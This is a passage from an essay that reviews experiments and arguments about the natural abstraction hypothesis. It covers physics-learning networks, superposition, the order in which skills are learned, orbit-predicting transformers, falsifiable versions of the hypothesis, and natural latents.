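The test therefore detects degrees of similarity, but the researcher still has to decide whether 0.43 counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and show that definitions that don't specify a level lead to absurd results. Researchers can, however, state the level before training the networks.

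Wentworth's reason for caring about the hypothesis narrows the choice. An engineer who finds the concept of a tree in one AI system wants to use that knowledge in the next one. If she knows that another network adds by going around circles, she knows what to look for, but a method she learned for controlling frequency 14 in one network may have no effect in a network that doesn't use that frequency. She would need the second network to encode the same variable, or at least one she can translate into it.

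### Do separately trained networks find the same physics?

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) examines a similar question about theories. The networks must predict the acceleration of a moving object, such as a weight on a spring, from its position x and velocity y. Each network first learns a function S(x, y) for each physical system. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then combines 172 expressions built from x, y and the derivatives of S.

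Physics has two standard choices for S. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, T + V, where T is kinetic and V is potential energy. The Lagrangian is usually T − V. Either can give the correct motion with the right final layer, so the researchers could see which one the networks would learn.

The final-layer weights varied a lot between seeds. Seeds also failed at different points as the systems became harder, one at the pendulum, another at gravity, and a third at a relativistic spring. But when Fu and colleagues reduced the expressions in each final layer to the single pattern that explained most of their variation, 50 networks trained on the same system usually had strongly correlated patterns. They conclude, with some caveats, that two AI scientists agree.

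On simple systems, the common pattern turned out to be mainly the true acceleration, which weakens the result considerably. The weighted expressions in the final layer must add up to the predicted acceleration, so all accurate networks would share this pattern whatever theory they had learned. This agreement therefore belongs near the bottom of the table, close to agreement about the answers.

The functions S are more informative about the theories. On the ordinary spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned an S closer to a Hamiltonian. But for a spring with unit mass and stiffness, the Hamiltonian, S = ½y² + ½x², and the Lagrangian, S = ½y² − ½x², both lead to the correct acceleration, −x, once the final layer changes a sign. So the majority probably reflects a bias that the networks share rather than a property of the spring.

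On harder systems, most networks switched to Lagrangians. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates made this likely. The networks received velocity, but the Hamiltonian method needs momentum, which is no longer proportional to velocity once relativity matters. A Hamiltonian can't achieve a low error in these coordinates, so the convergence on Lagrangians doesn't show that Lagrangians describe physics more naturally. They suggest letting the networks learn their own coordinates, which would be a much better test.

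The most relevant finding by Fu and colleagues for the hypothesis may be that networks relied on fewer expressions as they had to model more systems. In one network, the number of expressions that mattered for the ordinary spring fell from 20 to 6 as it learned three further systems, and the average over 1,000 seeds also fell. This fits the suggestion by Huh and colleagues that networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Networks that learn a single toy task may therefore vary more than networks that have to model a large part of the world. But the order of training still mattered, because the networks relied more on other expressions when the harder systems were introduced first.

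## Limited capacity and incomplete learning as causes of divergence

A network trained only to model springs does not need to learn about gravity, and a very small network may lack the capacity to do so. When two such networks learn different abstractions, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can answer that each has learned only some of the natural ones. This is often a fair answer, but it could explain away any disagreement, so it is worth accepting only if it makes further predictions that hold.

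### Subsets of a shared list

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. In one of its examples, a tarantula attends lectures on Bulgarian history and is elected president of Bulgaria, but still has no concept of Bulgaria because it lacks the hardware for one. The essay predicts that defenders of the hypothesis will dismiss this case, along with any other in which two systems differ in their senses, surroundings, constraints or goals. With all those cases excluded, the hypothesis would claim little more than that identical systems form identical concepts.

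In his reply, Wentworth accepts only some of these exemptions. He agrees that the systems need mostly the same environment. Their goals and constraints can differ, as long as these reward fairly general abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. Their senses can differ too, but he expects that the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before they agree. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. A weaker or narrower agent will typically use a subset of the natural abstractions, and two weak agents with similar senses or goals will tend to have similar subsets.

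This combines subclaims 1a and 1c, and an invented example shows what it predicts. Suppose there are N = 10 natural abstractions, and two learners hold k₁ and k₂ of them, picked at random. Each abstraction on the first learner's list has a probability of k₂/N of being on the second's, so the average number they share is

k₁ · k₂ / N.

| First learner holds | Second learner holds | Shared on average | Share of first list | Share of second list |
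|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 80% | 40% |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 80% | 80% |

Suppose two learners each acquire four abstractions at random from the same pool of ten. They have about a 7% chance of sharing none. If each acquires eight instead, they must share at least six. Overlap therefore rises with capacity, so disagreement between two low-capacity learners is weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

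Rising overlap between learners as their capacity grows is poor evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose two learners each choose at random among equally good summaries of the world. Doubling their capacity from four summaries to eight doubles the expected fraction they share, whether there are ten summaries to choose from (40% to 80%) or a thousand (0.4% to 0.8%). The overlap approaches 100% at a lower capacity when there are fewer summaries.

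Limited capacity can explain why a learner lacks a natural abstraction, but not why it uses a concept outside the set of natural abstractions. Wentworth says the hypothesis makes a nontrivial prediction even for weak agents, because that set is discrete. A small network may track a gear's speed and ignore its temperature, but its size would not explain why it tracked an arbitrary blend of the two instead.

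Too much capacity can also cause divergence. The same essay describes a game on a grid of 36 pixels, where a player scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every pixel and never use the concept of a top half, while a program under pressure to be short will use it. Wentworth accepts that a system could do without natural abstractions by using exponentially more computation or data. He claims only that correct reasoning relies on them when it uses little computation and data. No system has enough computing power to simulate the real world atom by atom, but in toy experiments a network may well be large enough to memorize the whole task.

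### What a small network leaves out

Real learners don't pick abstractions at random. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a toy model that shows what a network keeps when it runs short of room. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a slightly modified version. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. Feature i is present with probability p_i. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

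h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

W and b are adjustable weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the average squared difference between y and x.

The network can handle the shortage in two ways. It can give each of the m most frequent features its own direction and drop the rest, which makes its error proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, Σ p_i for i > m. Or it can use superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions along directions that partly overlap. This keeps every feature, but each one slightly activates others. Superposition helps more when features are rare and similar in frequency, and the researchers could also increase or decrease it by changing the weight decay.

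A network that copes with limited capacity by dropping rare features learns a subset of the features in its data. Two small networks trained on the same data should drop the same rare features, so they could agree completely at any size. They should differ when the feature frequencies in their data differ.

But the researchers found that four families of open language models are in strong superposition. These models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The typical squared overlap between two directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so it falls from 0.001 to 0.00025 when a model grows from 1,000 dimensions to 4,000. If abstract concepts behave like tokens, a small language model has many of the same features as a large one, but with more noise. A defender of the hypothesis who blames a small model's size for a missing concept should then expect to find a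 faint version of that concept in the model.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for all of a network's features still approximately recovers the most prevalent ones instead of inventing blends. The result applies to networks whose activity is a sparse combination of basic features. One condition is that any two features sometimes occur apart, although a further theorem allows for hierarchies such as animal and dog. The paper gives the example of someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might invent the single word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for tree and sidewalk. If the assumptions hold, a learner with limited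 capacity learns a subset of the list instead of merging concepts, as Wentworth's argument requires.

### An order that training can cut short

A network with enough capacity may still not have finished learning. If all networks learn the same things in the same order, a network stopped early will have learned only the first part of what a network trained for longer learns.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the order in which language models learn skills by giving 91 small tasks to copies saved at different points in training. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A skill counted as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold.

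The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about who a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change case, change word forms, and translate, and they learned to solve multi-step problems late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one heavy in code and the other in ordinary language.

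The orders matched much less well when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass such a threshold early without being able to do the task. That is plausible, but the headline result then depends on how the threshold is defined. Chained tasks also depended less strictly on their parts than one might expect. Of 76 comparisons, 54 fit the expected order, while in the other 22 the combined skill appeared before at least one of its parts.

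A model's size seems to affect the order in which it learns skills more than its family does. The order in OLMo-2 1B was closer to that in Pythia 1.4B, a model from another developer (0.92), than to that in the larger OLMo-2 13B (0.72). Part of this is probably an artifact, because all skills that a model never learned tie for last place in its order, and two small models will tend to fail at the same tasks.

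These are skills rather than concepts, and two networks could acquire a skill at the same point by different means. Still, a shared order makes it possible to test whether incomplete training explains a divergence. The less trained model should lack the items learned late, so a model that lacks an early item but has many late ones needs another explanation.

### When one solution is enough

Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in *Take 5* (2022), which he called laziness. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, a second way doesn't improve its score, so training does little to develop one. Researchers call the underlying effect gradient starvation. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of p, and training minimizes −log p. The signal that adjusts every useful feature is then proportional to 1 − p. When p = 0.5, a feature that the network hasn't learned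 yet receives a signal of 0.5. If a shortcut raises p to 0.99, the signal falls to 0.01, and the network learns that feature fifty times more slowly.

Steiner concludes that the abstractions a network learns may depend strongly on its initial weights. Techniques that encourage exploration can help, but a network that finds a better method may then forget the old one. He expects both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful.

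He also separates useful abstractions from vital ones, without which an agent can't do certain tasks at all. A network always has an incentive to learn the vital ones, and its error shows whether it has learned them. But he suspects that only very basic concepts, such as discrete objects, are vital, and that "human values" is not. He admits that he may be attacking a position nobody holds. Wentworth's definition, based on local selection, falls between useful and vital.

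A network may fail to learn a feature because it is too small, because it was not trained enough, or because it can perform its tasks without the feature. In the last case, making the network larger does not help, but giving it harder and more varied tasks might. This is also why Huh and colleagues expected training on many tasks to leave less room for differences between networks. A defender of the hypothesis who cites incomplete learning should therefore say which cause applies, because each calls for a different experiment.

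### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that applies to much more than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that has learned to predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

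The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a new task with little data. They reasoned that if the network had organized its knowledge around masses, relative positions and velocities, it should use these quantities to generalize from a few examples.

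In one test, they made 100 small datasets in which the target was a simple function of those quantities. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. In another, the target was the force on a planet,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network received 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system and predicted the others poorly.

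The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when it used predictions from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

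Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. They trained networks of five designs to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, and about 90% or more of the networks' top choices were legal. They then fine-tuned some of the networks to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained errors, but these left the set of legal moves unchanged. Networks of all five designs also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This fits Steiner's argument well, since predicting legal moves requires only part of the board, and the networks seem to have learned little beyond that part.

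### Newton's description or Kepler's

Two follow-ups from February 2026 changed the conclusion about orbits in different ways. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the training setup. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens with random initial representations, which did not encode that position 3,000 is next to position 3,001. Even after training, a linear readout of the coordinates from the token representations explained only 86% of their variation. Without a precise representation of a planet's position, a network can hardly compute the force on it.

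In a simpler test with waves, widening the token representations beyond about eight dimensions helped little, and with 7,000 tokens, going from 32 dimensions to 768 may have made results worse. Reducing the number of tokens to 128 helped a great deal. The researchers then replaced the tokens with plain coordinates and added noise to past positions during training to keep small errors from building up.

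The network still didn't become Newtonian until they shortened its memory. They checked which quantities a linear readout could recover from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force (share of variation explained) | Shape of the ellipse | Error in long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

When the network can see many past positions, it in effect fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as Kepler did, but when it can see only two, it computes the force. Two positions are enough in principle because they give a planet's location and velocity. But the researchers chose this limit because they already knew that Newton's law requires nothing more. They also used idealized orbits around a fixed sun of constant mass, which makes the force easier to learn than in the original data.

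Limited capacity explains these results poorly. The network with the longer memory had more information and predicted better, yet it represented force less precisely than the restricted one. A defender can reply that force and ellipses are both human concepts and that each network encoded both, at 0.9 or better. The ellipse may even be the more natural of the two by Wentworth's standard. A planet's ellipse stays the same in this simulated world, so it carries information about the distant future, while the force at one moment mainly helps to predict the next moment. Newton's law is valuable because it also covers falling apples and tides, which these networks never encountered.

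The other follow-up, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), questioned the test itself. It repeated the original orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear readout to its activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's predictions of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the raw inputs and 0.05 after full fine-tuning in the manner of Vafa and colleagues.

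Fine-tuning seems to have erased the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. In the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass, and the network could reduce its error without retaining much of what it had learned. Speed and distance became harder to read from its later layers. A formula search on the linear readout found a term proportional to 1/r² and an extra term that isn't in Newton's law. The readout was off by about 25% on average, so the network had at best an approximate version of the force.

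Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear readout of energy from the unchanged networks reached a correlation of only about 0.2, as expected. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the networks to predict energy during the test.

Vafa and colleagues avoided readouts, however, because several descriptions of the same system may be readable from a network at once, and a readout can't show which one the network uses. Both results can therefore be right. Force was roughly present in the network, but the network didn't rely on it when learning something new. The readout is encouraging for an engineer who hopes to find a human concept inside an AI system, but a little further training can remove the concept.

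### Three checks on the excuse

Blaming capacity is legitimate when a researcher has some evidence of limited capacity other than the disagreement itself, and when three predictions hold:

- Divergence shrinks as the systems grow and train for longer.
- The stronger system has the weaker system's concepts.
- A system learns a missing concept quickly once a task requires it.

Limited capacity doesn't explain why two large, well-trained systems differ if each has concepts that the other lacks and doesn't readily learn.

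The evidence that models converge as they get larger is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agree more, but this trend seems to hold only for coarse groupings. The order of learning doesn't visibly converge with size either. Its correlation between Pythia's 12-billion-weight model and OLMo-2's 13-billion-weight model was 0.83, lower than the 0.92 between the families' 1.4- and 1-billion-weight models. The small models' shared failures probably raise the 0.92, so this comparison can't rule out a real trend.

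*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics under 25 test conditions. Larger size and pretraining improved the results in some conditions but didn't reliably remove the models' biases. The study measured prediction errors, so the models' internal concepts may have converged more than their errors did. Still, the results make it harder to assume that the remaining differences would disappear at a larger scale.

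Containment is a stricter requirement than the invented example suggests. If two learners acquire random subsets of ten abstractions, one that holds eight will have, on average, only 80% of those held by one with four. Full containment follows if both learn in the same order, or if the stronger one has nearly the whole list. Researchers should therefore report overlap in both directions. If limited capacity explains the divergence, most of the small model's features should appear in the large model, but many of the large model's features should be absent from the small one.

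The best measurement so far is of sparse autoencoders, not the models they describe. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on five different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair. The same comparison for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%.

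Earlier work had shown that a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as though the broad concept had been lost. In some of the hierarchies that Peng and colleagues tested, which covered word prefixes, places and species, the broad feature disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. A containment check that compares only two sizes could therefore suggest a failure that a third size would reverse.

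These experiments vary the size of the sparse autoencoder while the model stays fixed. They support the idea that a smaller autoencoder learns the more common of the features a larger one would find, but they don't show that a small language model's concepts reappear in a large one. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared features from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and describes it as plausible that many reflect similar concepts. The comparison relies on reading descriptions of the features. One example pairs a feature for commentary on economic inequality with one for legal terms about administration and tax, which is such a loose match that almost any two models would meet the same standard.

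It is harder to say how quickly a system should learn a missing concept. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that people needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find flowers. A commenter replied that some deafblind people learn to follow speech by touch and come to use the same concepts as everyone else. Neither example sets a threshold for learning speed, so the check needs a comparison, such as how long the same network takes to learn an arbitrary concept of similar complexity.

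The experiments by Vafa and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, since they also fine-tuned untrained networks on the Othello tasks. If a network had learned the concept of a board position by learning to play, then after fine-tuning it should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test when it had first learned to play, and 0.71 when it had no prior training. Learning to play improved the scores of the other four designs, one of them from 0.23 to 0.63, but it made networks of all five designs worse at telling different positions apart. This seems to count against incomplete learning as the explanation, because the networks had seen millions of games and still didn't pick up the board readily when a task called for it. The result isn't conclusive, however, because the orbit replication shows that fine-tuning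 on a narrow dataset can destroy a concept the network already had.

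## Versions of the hypothesis that an observation could refute

Limited capacity is only one of the excuses that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can give when two systems turn out to have different concepts. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic of the hypothesis asks which disagreement would refute it, and goes through a series of cases in which he expects defenders to say that the disagreement does not count.

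Suppose two systems watch the same scene with the same goals, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. The first forms a concept of blue and the second doesn't. This wouldn't count against the hypothesis, because the second system never received the color information. The critic suspects that giving a system poor enough senses could remove almost any abstraction.

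The environment can also explain why a system lacks a concept. Someone who has lived only on North Sentinel Island, cut off from the rest of the world, has no concept of a laptop. This would count against the hypothesis only if he still lacked the concept after moving to a city and working on a laptop every day as a programmer.

The remaining cases use the pixel game from the previous section, in which a player scores for black pixels in the top half of a 6-by-6 grid and white pixels in the bottom half. If a penalty on long programs applies to only one of two players, only that player is likely to use the concept of a top half. The critic expects defenders of the hypothesis to attribute this difference to the penalty.

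He then applies the same penalty to both players and changes the goal. Player B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square, so it should learn "rim" and "middle" and have no use for halves. Each half contains 8 pixels of the inner square and 10 of the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim.

If defenders excuse all these cases, the remaining hypothesis is close to the critic's "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that systems will agree if they are the same in every respect.

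### What Wentworth would accept as a refutation

Wentworth's reply, described earlier, requires a shared environment, so the islander is not a counterexample, but it does not require similar goals, constraints or senses. He calls a failure to converge across different goals and constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. Different senses wouldn't explain a lasting failure to converge either, because a capable system could work around them. With a black-and-white camera, for example, it could compare the brightness of things with and without a red filter over the lens. If it had filters and a use for the information but never developed anything like the concept of color, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

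The pixel game doesn't meet his condition that the systems have a reason to acquire fairly general abilities and actually acquire them. Each player has a single fixed goal, and there is almost nothing to learn from the board. If the starting pixels are independent, knowing one part of the board doesn't help predict another, so there is no structure for an abstraction to summarize. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that the halves and the rim come from the scoring rules rather than the board. If both players used the same board, each would need to predict the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn both sets of concepts.

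So the pixel game doesn't refute Wentworth's version, but that conclusion depends heavily on what "generally capable" means. He says that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that were the definition of generality, no observation could refute the hypothesis, because any system that lacked the abstractions would not count as general. Researchers therefore need a measure of capability defined without reference to abstractions.

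### Measuring capability separately

One option is to hide randomly chosen parts of an environment, have the system predict them from the rest, and compare its error with the lowest that any system has achieved with similar computation and data. This score doesn't depend on human categories. The hidden parts must be varied, because the orbit-predicting network from the previous section was nearly perfect at its one task but did badly on a new task that required the force on a planet.

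A researcher could also train a system without revealing the final tasks, then count how many it masters with limited practice. Wentworth has argued that some goals favor general intelligence because the agent learns only later what it has to achieve, as in a board game whose winning condition is secret until halfway through. The pixel game has 2^36 (about 69 billion) possible target boards, so a player that learns its target late can't have prepared a separate program for each one.

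Neither measure is perfectly neutral, because someone has to choose the scenes and tasks. Only systems that have the concept of a species would score well on a test full of questions about animal species, so the high scorers would be guaranteed to share that concept. Random prediction avoids most of this problem. Fixing the tasks and the pass mark before anyone inspects the systems' concepts also helps. A system that passes but lacks an abstraction the hypothesis predicts then counts against the hypothesis, and nobody can reclassify it as incapable because it lacks that abstraction.

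### When is it fair to blame an assumption?

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with other assumptions. Astronomers had already faced this problem when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and instead rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody could confirm the planet he proposed, and explaining the anomaly required Einstein's theory of gravity.

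The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists may protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these succeed. He called a line of research degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the fact. By this standard, blaming a network's small size for a missing concept is legitimate if it leads to the prediction that larger networks will have the concept. Adding "with similar goals" to the hypothesis because systems with different goals disagreed would be degenerating, since the addition predicts nothing new.

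The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Two networks trained on the same photographs will probably agree whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so comparing them is not a severe test of it.

### Four versions that can fail

The table restates subclaims 1a to 1d so that an observation could refute each one. "The list" means the concepts that researchers write down before the experiment.

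| Subclaim | Version that can fail | Observation against it | Auxiliary assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: one small set | Capable systems with different goals draw on a pool of concepts that stops growing as researchers add systems | Each new system adds about as many new concepts as the one before | Shared environment; repeated measurements of one system find the same concepts |
| 1b: roughly discrete | Along a continuous family of blends, the concepts in use gather at a few points | Concepts in use are spread along the whole family | The method can tell which variables a system uses, not just which ones it contains |
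| 1c: general systems can learn all of it | A capable system learns a missing concept on the list faster than an arbitrary one of equal difficulty | It learns both equally slowly, or never learns the one on the list | Separate measure of capability; the data show the concept; a fair measure of difficulty |
| 1d: humans and networks both draw on it | Capable networks with little exposure to human-made data have most of the everyday concepts on the list | They lack most of them, although their environment contains the things in question | A simple translation would find the concepts; the concepts don't depend on human conventions |

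For 1a, suppose that there are 100 natural abstractions and each system uses 40 of them, picked at random. After m systems, the expected number of different concepts found is

100 · (1 − 0.6^m),

which gives 40, 64, 78, 87 and 92 for one to five systems. If the systems had no common pool, five of them would yield 200. An unreliable instrument can hide this difference. Paulo and Belrose kept finding new features when they fitted more autoencoders to a single language model, so a growing pool means little until researchers subtract the growth they would get by measuring one system repeatedly. A pool that levels off is also weak support if all the systems learned from the same data.

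The version of 1b is easiest to picture with the gear. Consider the family of concepts

cos θ · log ω + sin θ · log T,

where ω is the rotation speed and T the temperature. At θ = 0° the concept is pure speed, at 90° it is pure temperature, and every angle in between is one of the blends that discreteness rules out. If the concepts that different systems use were spread evenly over the angles, about 11% of them would lie within 5° of either end. If 1b is true, nearly all of them should. A few systems with odd blends wouldn't refute it, since Wentworth accepts that systems can simply be wrong about some things. The evidence also has to concern concepts in use. A network that encodes both speed and temperature contains every blend of the two, in the sense that a readout could extract it, so finding a readable blend proves nothing.

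Version 1c requires two concepts of equal difficulty, which is hard to establish because a concept's complexity depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Snow looks simple in a vocabulary that already contains the word "snow". One solution is to choose a listed concept and an arbitrary one that are equally hard for an untrained copy of the system to learn. If the trained system then learns the listed concept from far fewer examples than the arbitrary one, its general knowledge of the world must have brought it closer to the listed concept.

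The version in 1d matters most to an engineer who wants to find human concepts inside an AI system. Testing it requires networks trained on data that people did little to select, and a list of concepts that excludes conventional ones such as "landowner". It would clearly fail if a learner that had observed only forests from orbit passed a separate test of capability but had no concept that translated easily into "tree".

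The four versions can fail separately. If only 1b failed, learners might still share all the important information about gears, but an engineer who had found temperature in one learner would have to search for an unknown mixture of variables in the next.

### Too many abstractions

Discreteness would be of little use if the discrete set were enormous. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, objected that there are too many natural abstractions. He worried that a concept like "human values" could have many similar versions, all of them natural, so an engineer who looked for it would not know which one she had found.

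Robert Adragna has applied the same objection to natural latents, the mathematical form of the idea. All the dogs in a collection share the information that makes them dogs, but any smaller group of them, such as the gray dogs with three legs, shares further information and therefore has its own natural latent. Thirty dogs form more than a billion groups, so it is unclear which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI system to learn.

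One reply is that latents differ in how much of the world they help to predict. "Dog" helps to predict millions of animals over thousands of years, while the latent for three particular gray dogs helps to predict hardly anything. A system with limited memory should learn the widely useful latents first. This reply is plausible, but it makes naturalness a matter of degree, so it is less obvious why there should be a sharp list of natural abstractions.

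*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* explicitly treats naturalness as a matter of degree. It defines an abstraction as more natural the more strongly it is favored by learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. It concludes that AI systems will use the most natural version in each cluster of similar concepts, so the number of other versions matters less. For human values, it proposes that this version is a minimal summary of the values that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue. A reader objected that this concedes the point, because the version a system learns would differ from the version people want it to pursue.

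Abstractions can vary by degree and still be discrete if usefulness peaks sharply at a few of them. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggested that, under the strong form of the hypothesis, the efficiency of abstractions is "very punctuated", with a few efficient ones and large gaps between them. Researchers could test this on the gear family by forcing systems to use a blend at each angle and measuring the resulting prediction error, memory use or computation. The strong form predicts low values near 0° and 90° and much higher values in between. A flat curve would count against it, even if today's networks clustered at the ends for some other reason.

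### Natural latents as a source of predictions

Someone has to decide which concepts go on the list, and natural latents offer a way to do this without consulting people or networks. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that summarizes observed ones, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

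- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or at most some small ε.

H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once we know X₁. Mediation means that once we know Λ, learning one part gives us no further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. We can estimate the temperature from any chunk with enough molecules, and once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict those of a distant one.

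The main theorem says that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The two parts have nothing in common beyond what Bob's latent accounts for. Both parts reveal Λ, so Bob's latent must determine Λ too. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty is limited by

H(Λ | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red,

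where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent is from perfect mediation and ε_red how far Λ is from perfect redundancy.

This inequality requires only that Λ be redundant, and Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with a coin. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. Let Λ be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Λ exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty about Λ of 0.058 bits. Someone who knows only the bias is therefore uncertain about Λ by at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

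Naturalness is also necessary for the guarantee. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂, so Bob might use either as his latent. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his, whichever he picks, only if hers is redundant, meaning that it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

Real environments may fail to meet the theorem's conditions, even though no experiment can refute the theorem itself. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips that match 90% of the time, so they share about 0.53 bits of information. The only variable that can be determined with certainty from either flip alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why they usually match, so no exact natural latent exists. Alice could use X₁ as her latent and Bob could use X₂. Both would predict perfectly, but their latents would differ 10% of the time. If most regularities in the world were noisy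 in this way, the theorem would give no reason to expect agreement.

Using larger parts can make a variable approximately natural. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about how the die is loaded, but 500 rolls reveal it fairly well, so the loading is approximately natural over two batches of 500. It is an empirical question how often real environments behave like the batches and how often they behave like the noisy coins, and the answer could count against the hypothesis before anyone has trained a network.

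Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. If the positions of two particles follow bell curves of equal width and have a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits of information. The average of the two positions and the difference between them describe the same particles but share no information. Wentworth answers that physics acts locally, so space provides a strongly preferred way to divide things up. That works well for gears and gases, but it is harder to say what the preferred parts of a novel or a company would be.

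Two distant patches of a gear both reveal its speed and temperature, so the pair (ω, T) is approximately a natural latent over the patches. A single blend of speed and temperature passes the redundancy condition but fails mediation, because two gears with the same blend could be fast and cool or slow and hot, and each patch would still reveal which. Two different blends together carry the same information as speed and temperature, so both pairs are the same latent under the theorem. Separating speed from temperature requires looking beyond the gear. The gear and a metal bracket beside it share a temperature but not a rotation, so temperature alone is natural over those two. If this reasoning is right, learners that have to predict many different pairs of things should represent speed and temperature separately, while learners trained on one gear need not.

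The theorem guarantees little about how a trained network represents a natural latent. Suppose a network predicts X₂ from X₁ as well as possible, and all the information it uses passes through one layer. That layer then mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain the natural latent if there is one. But a layer that copied the whole input would also satisfy the theorem, as would one that stored the information in encrypted form.

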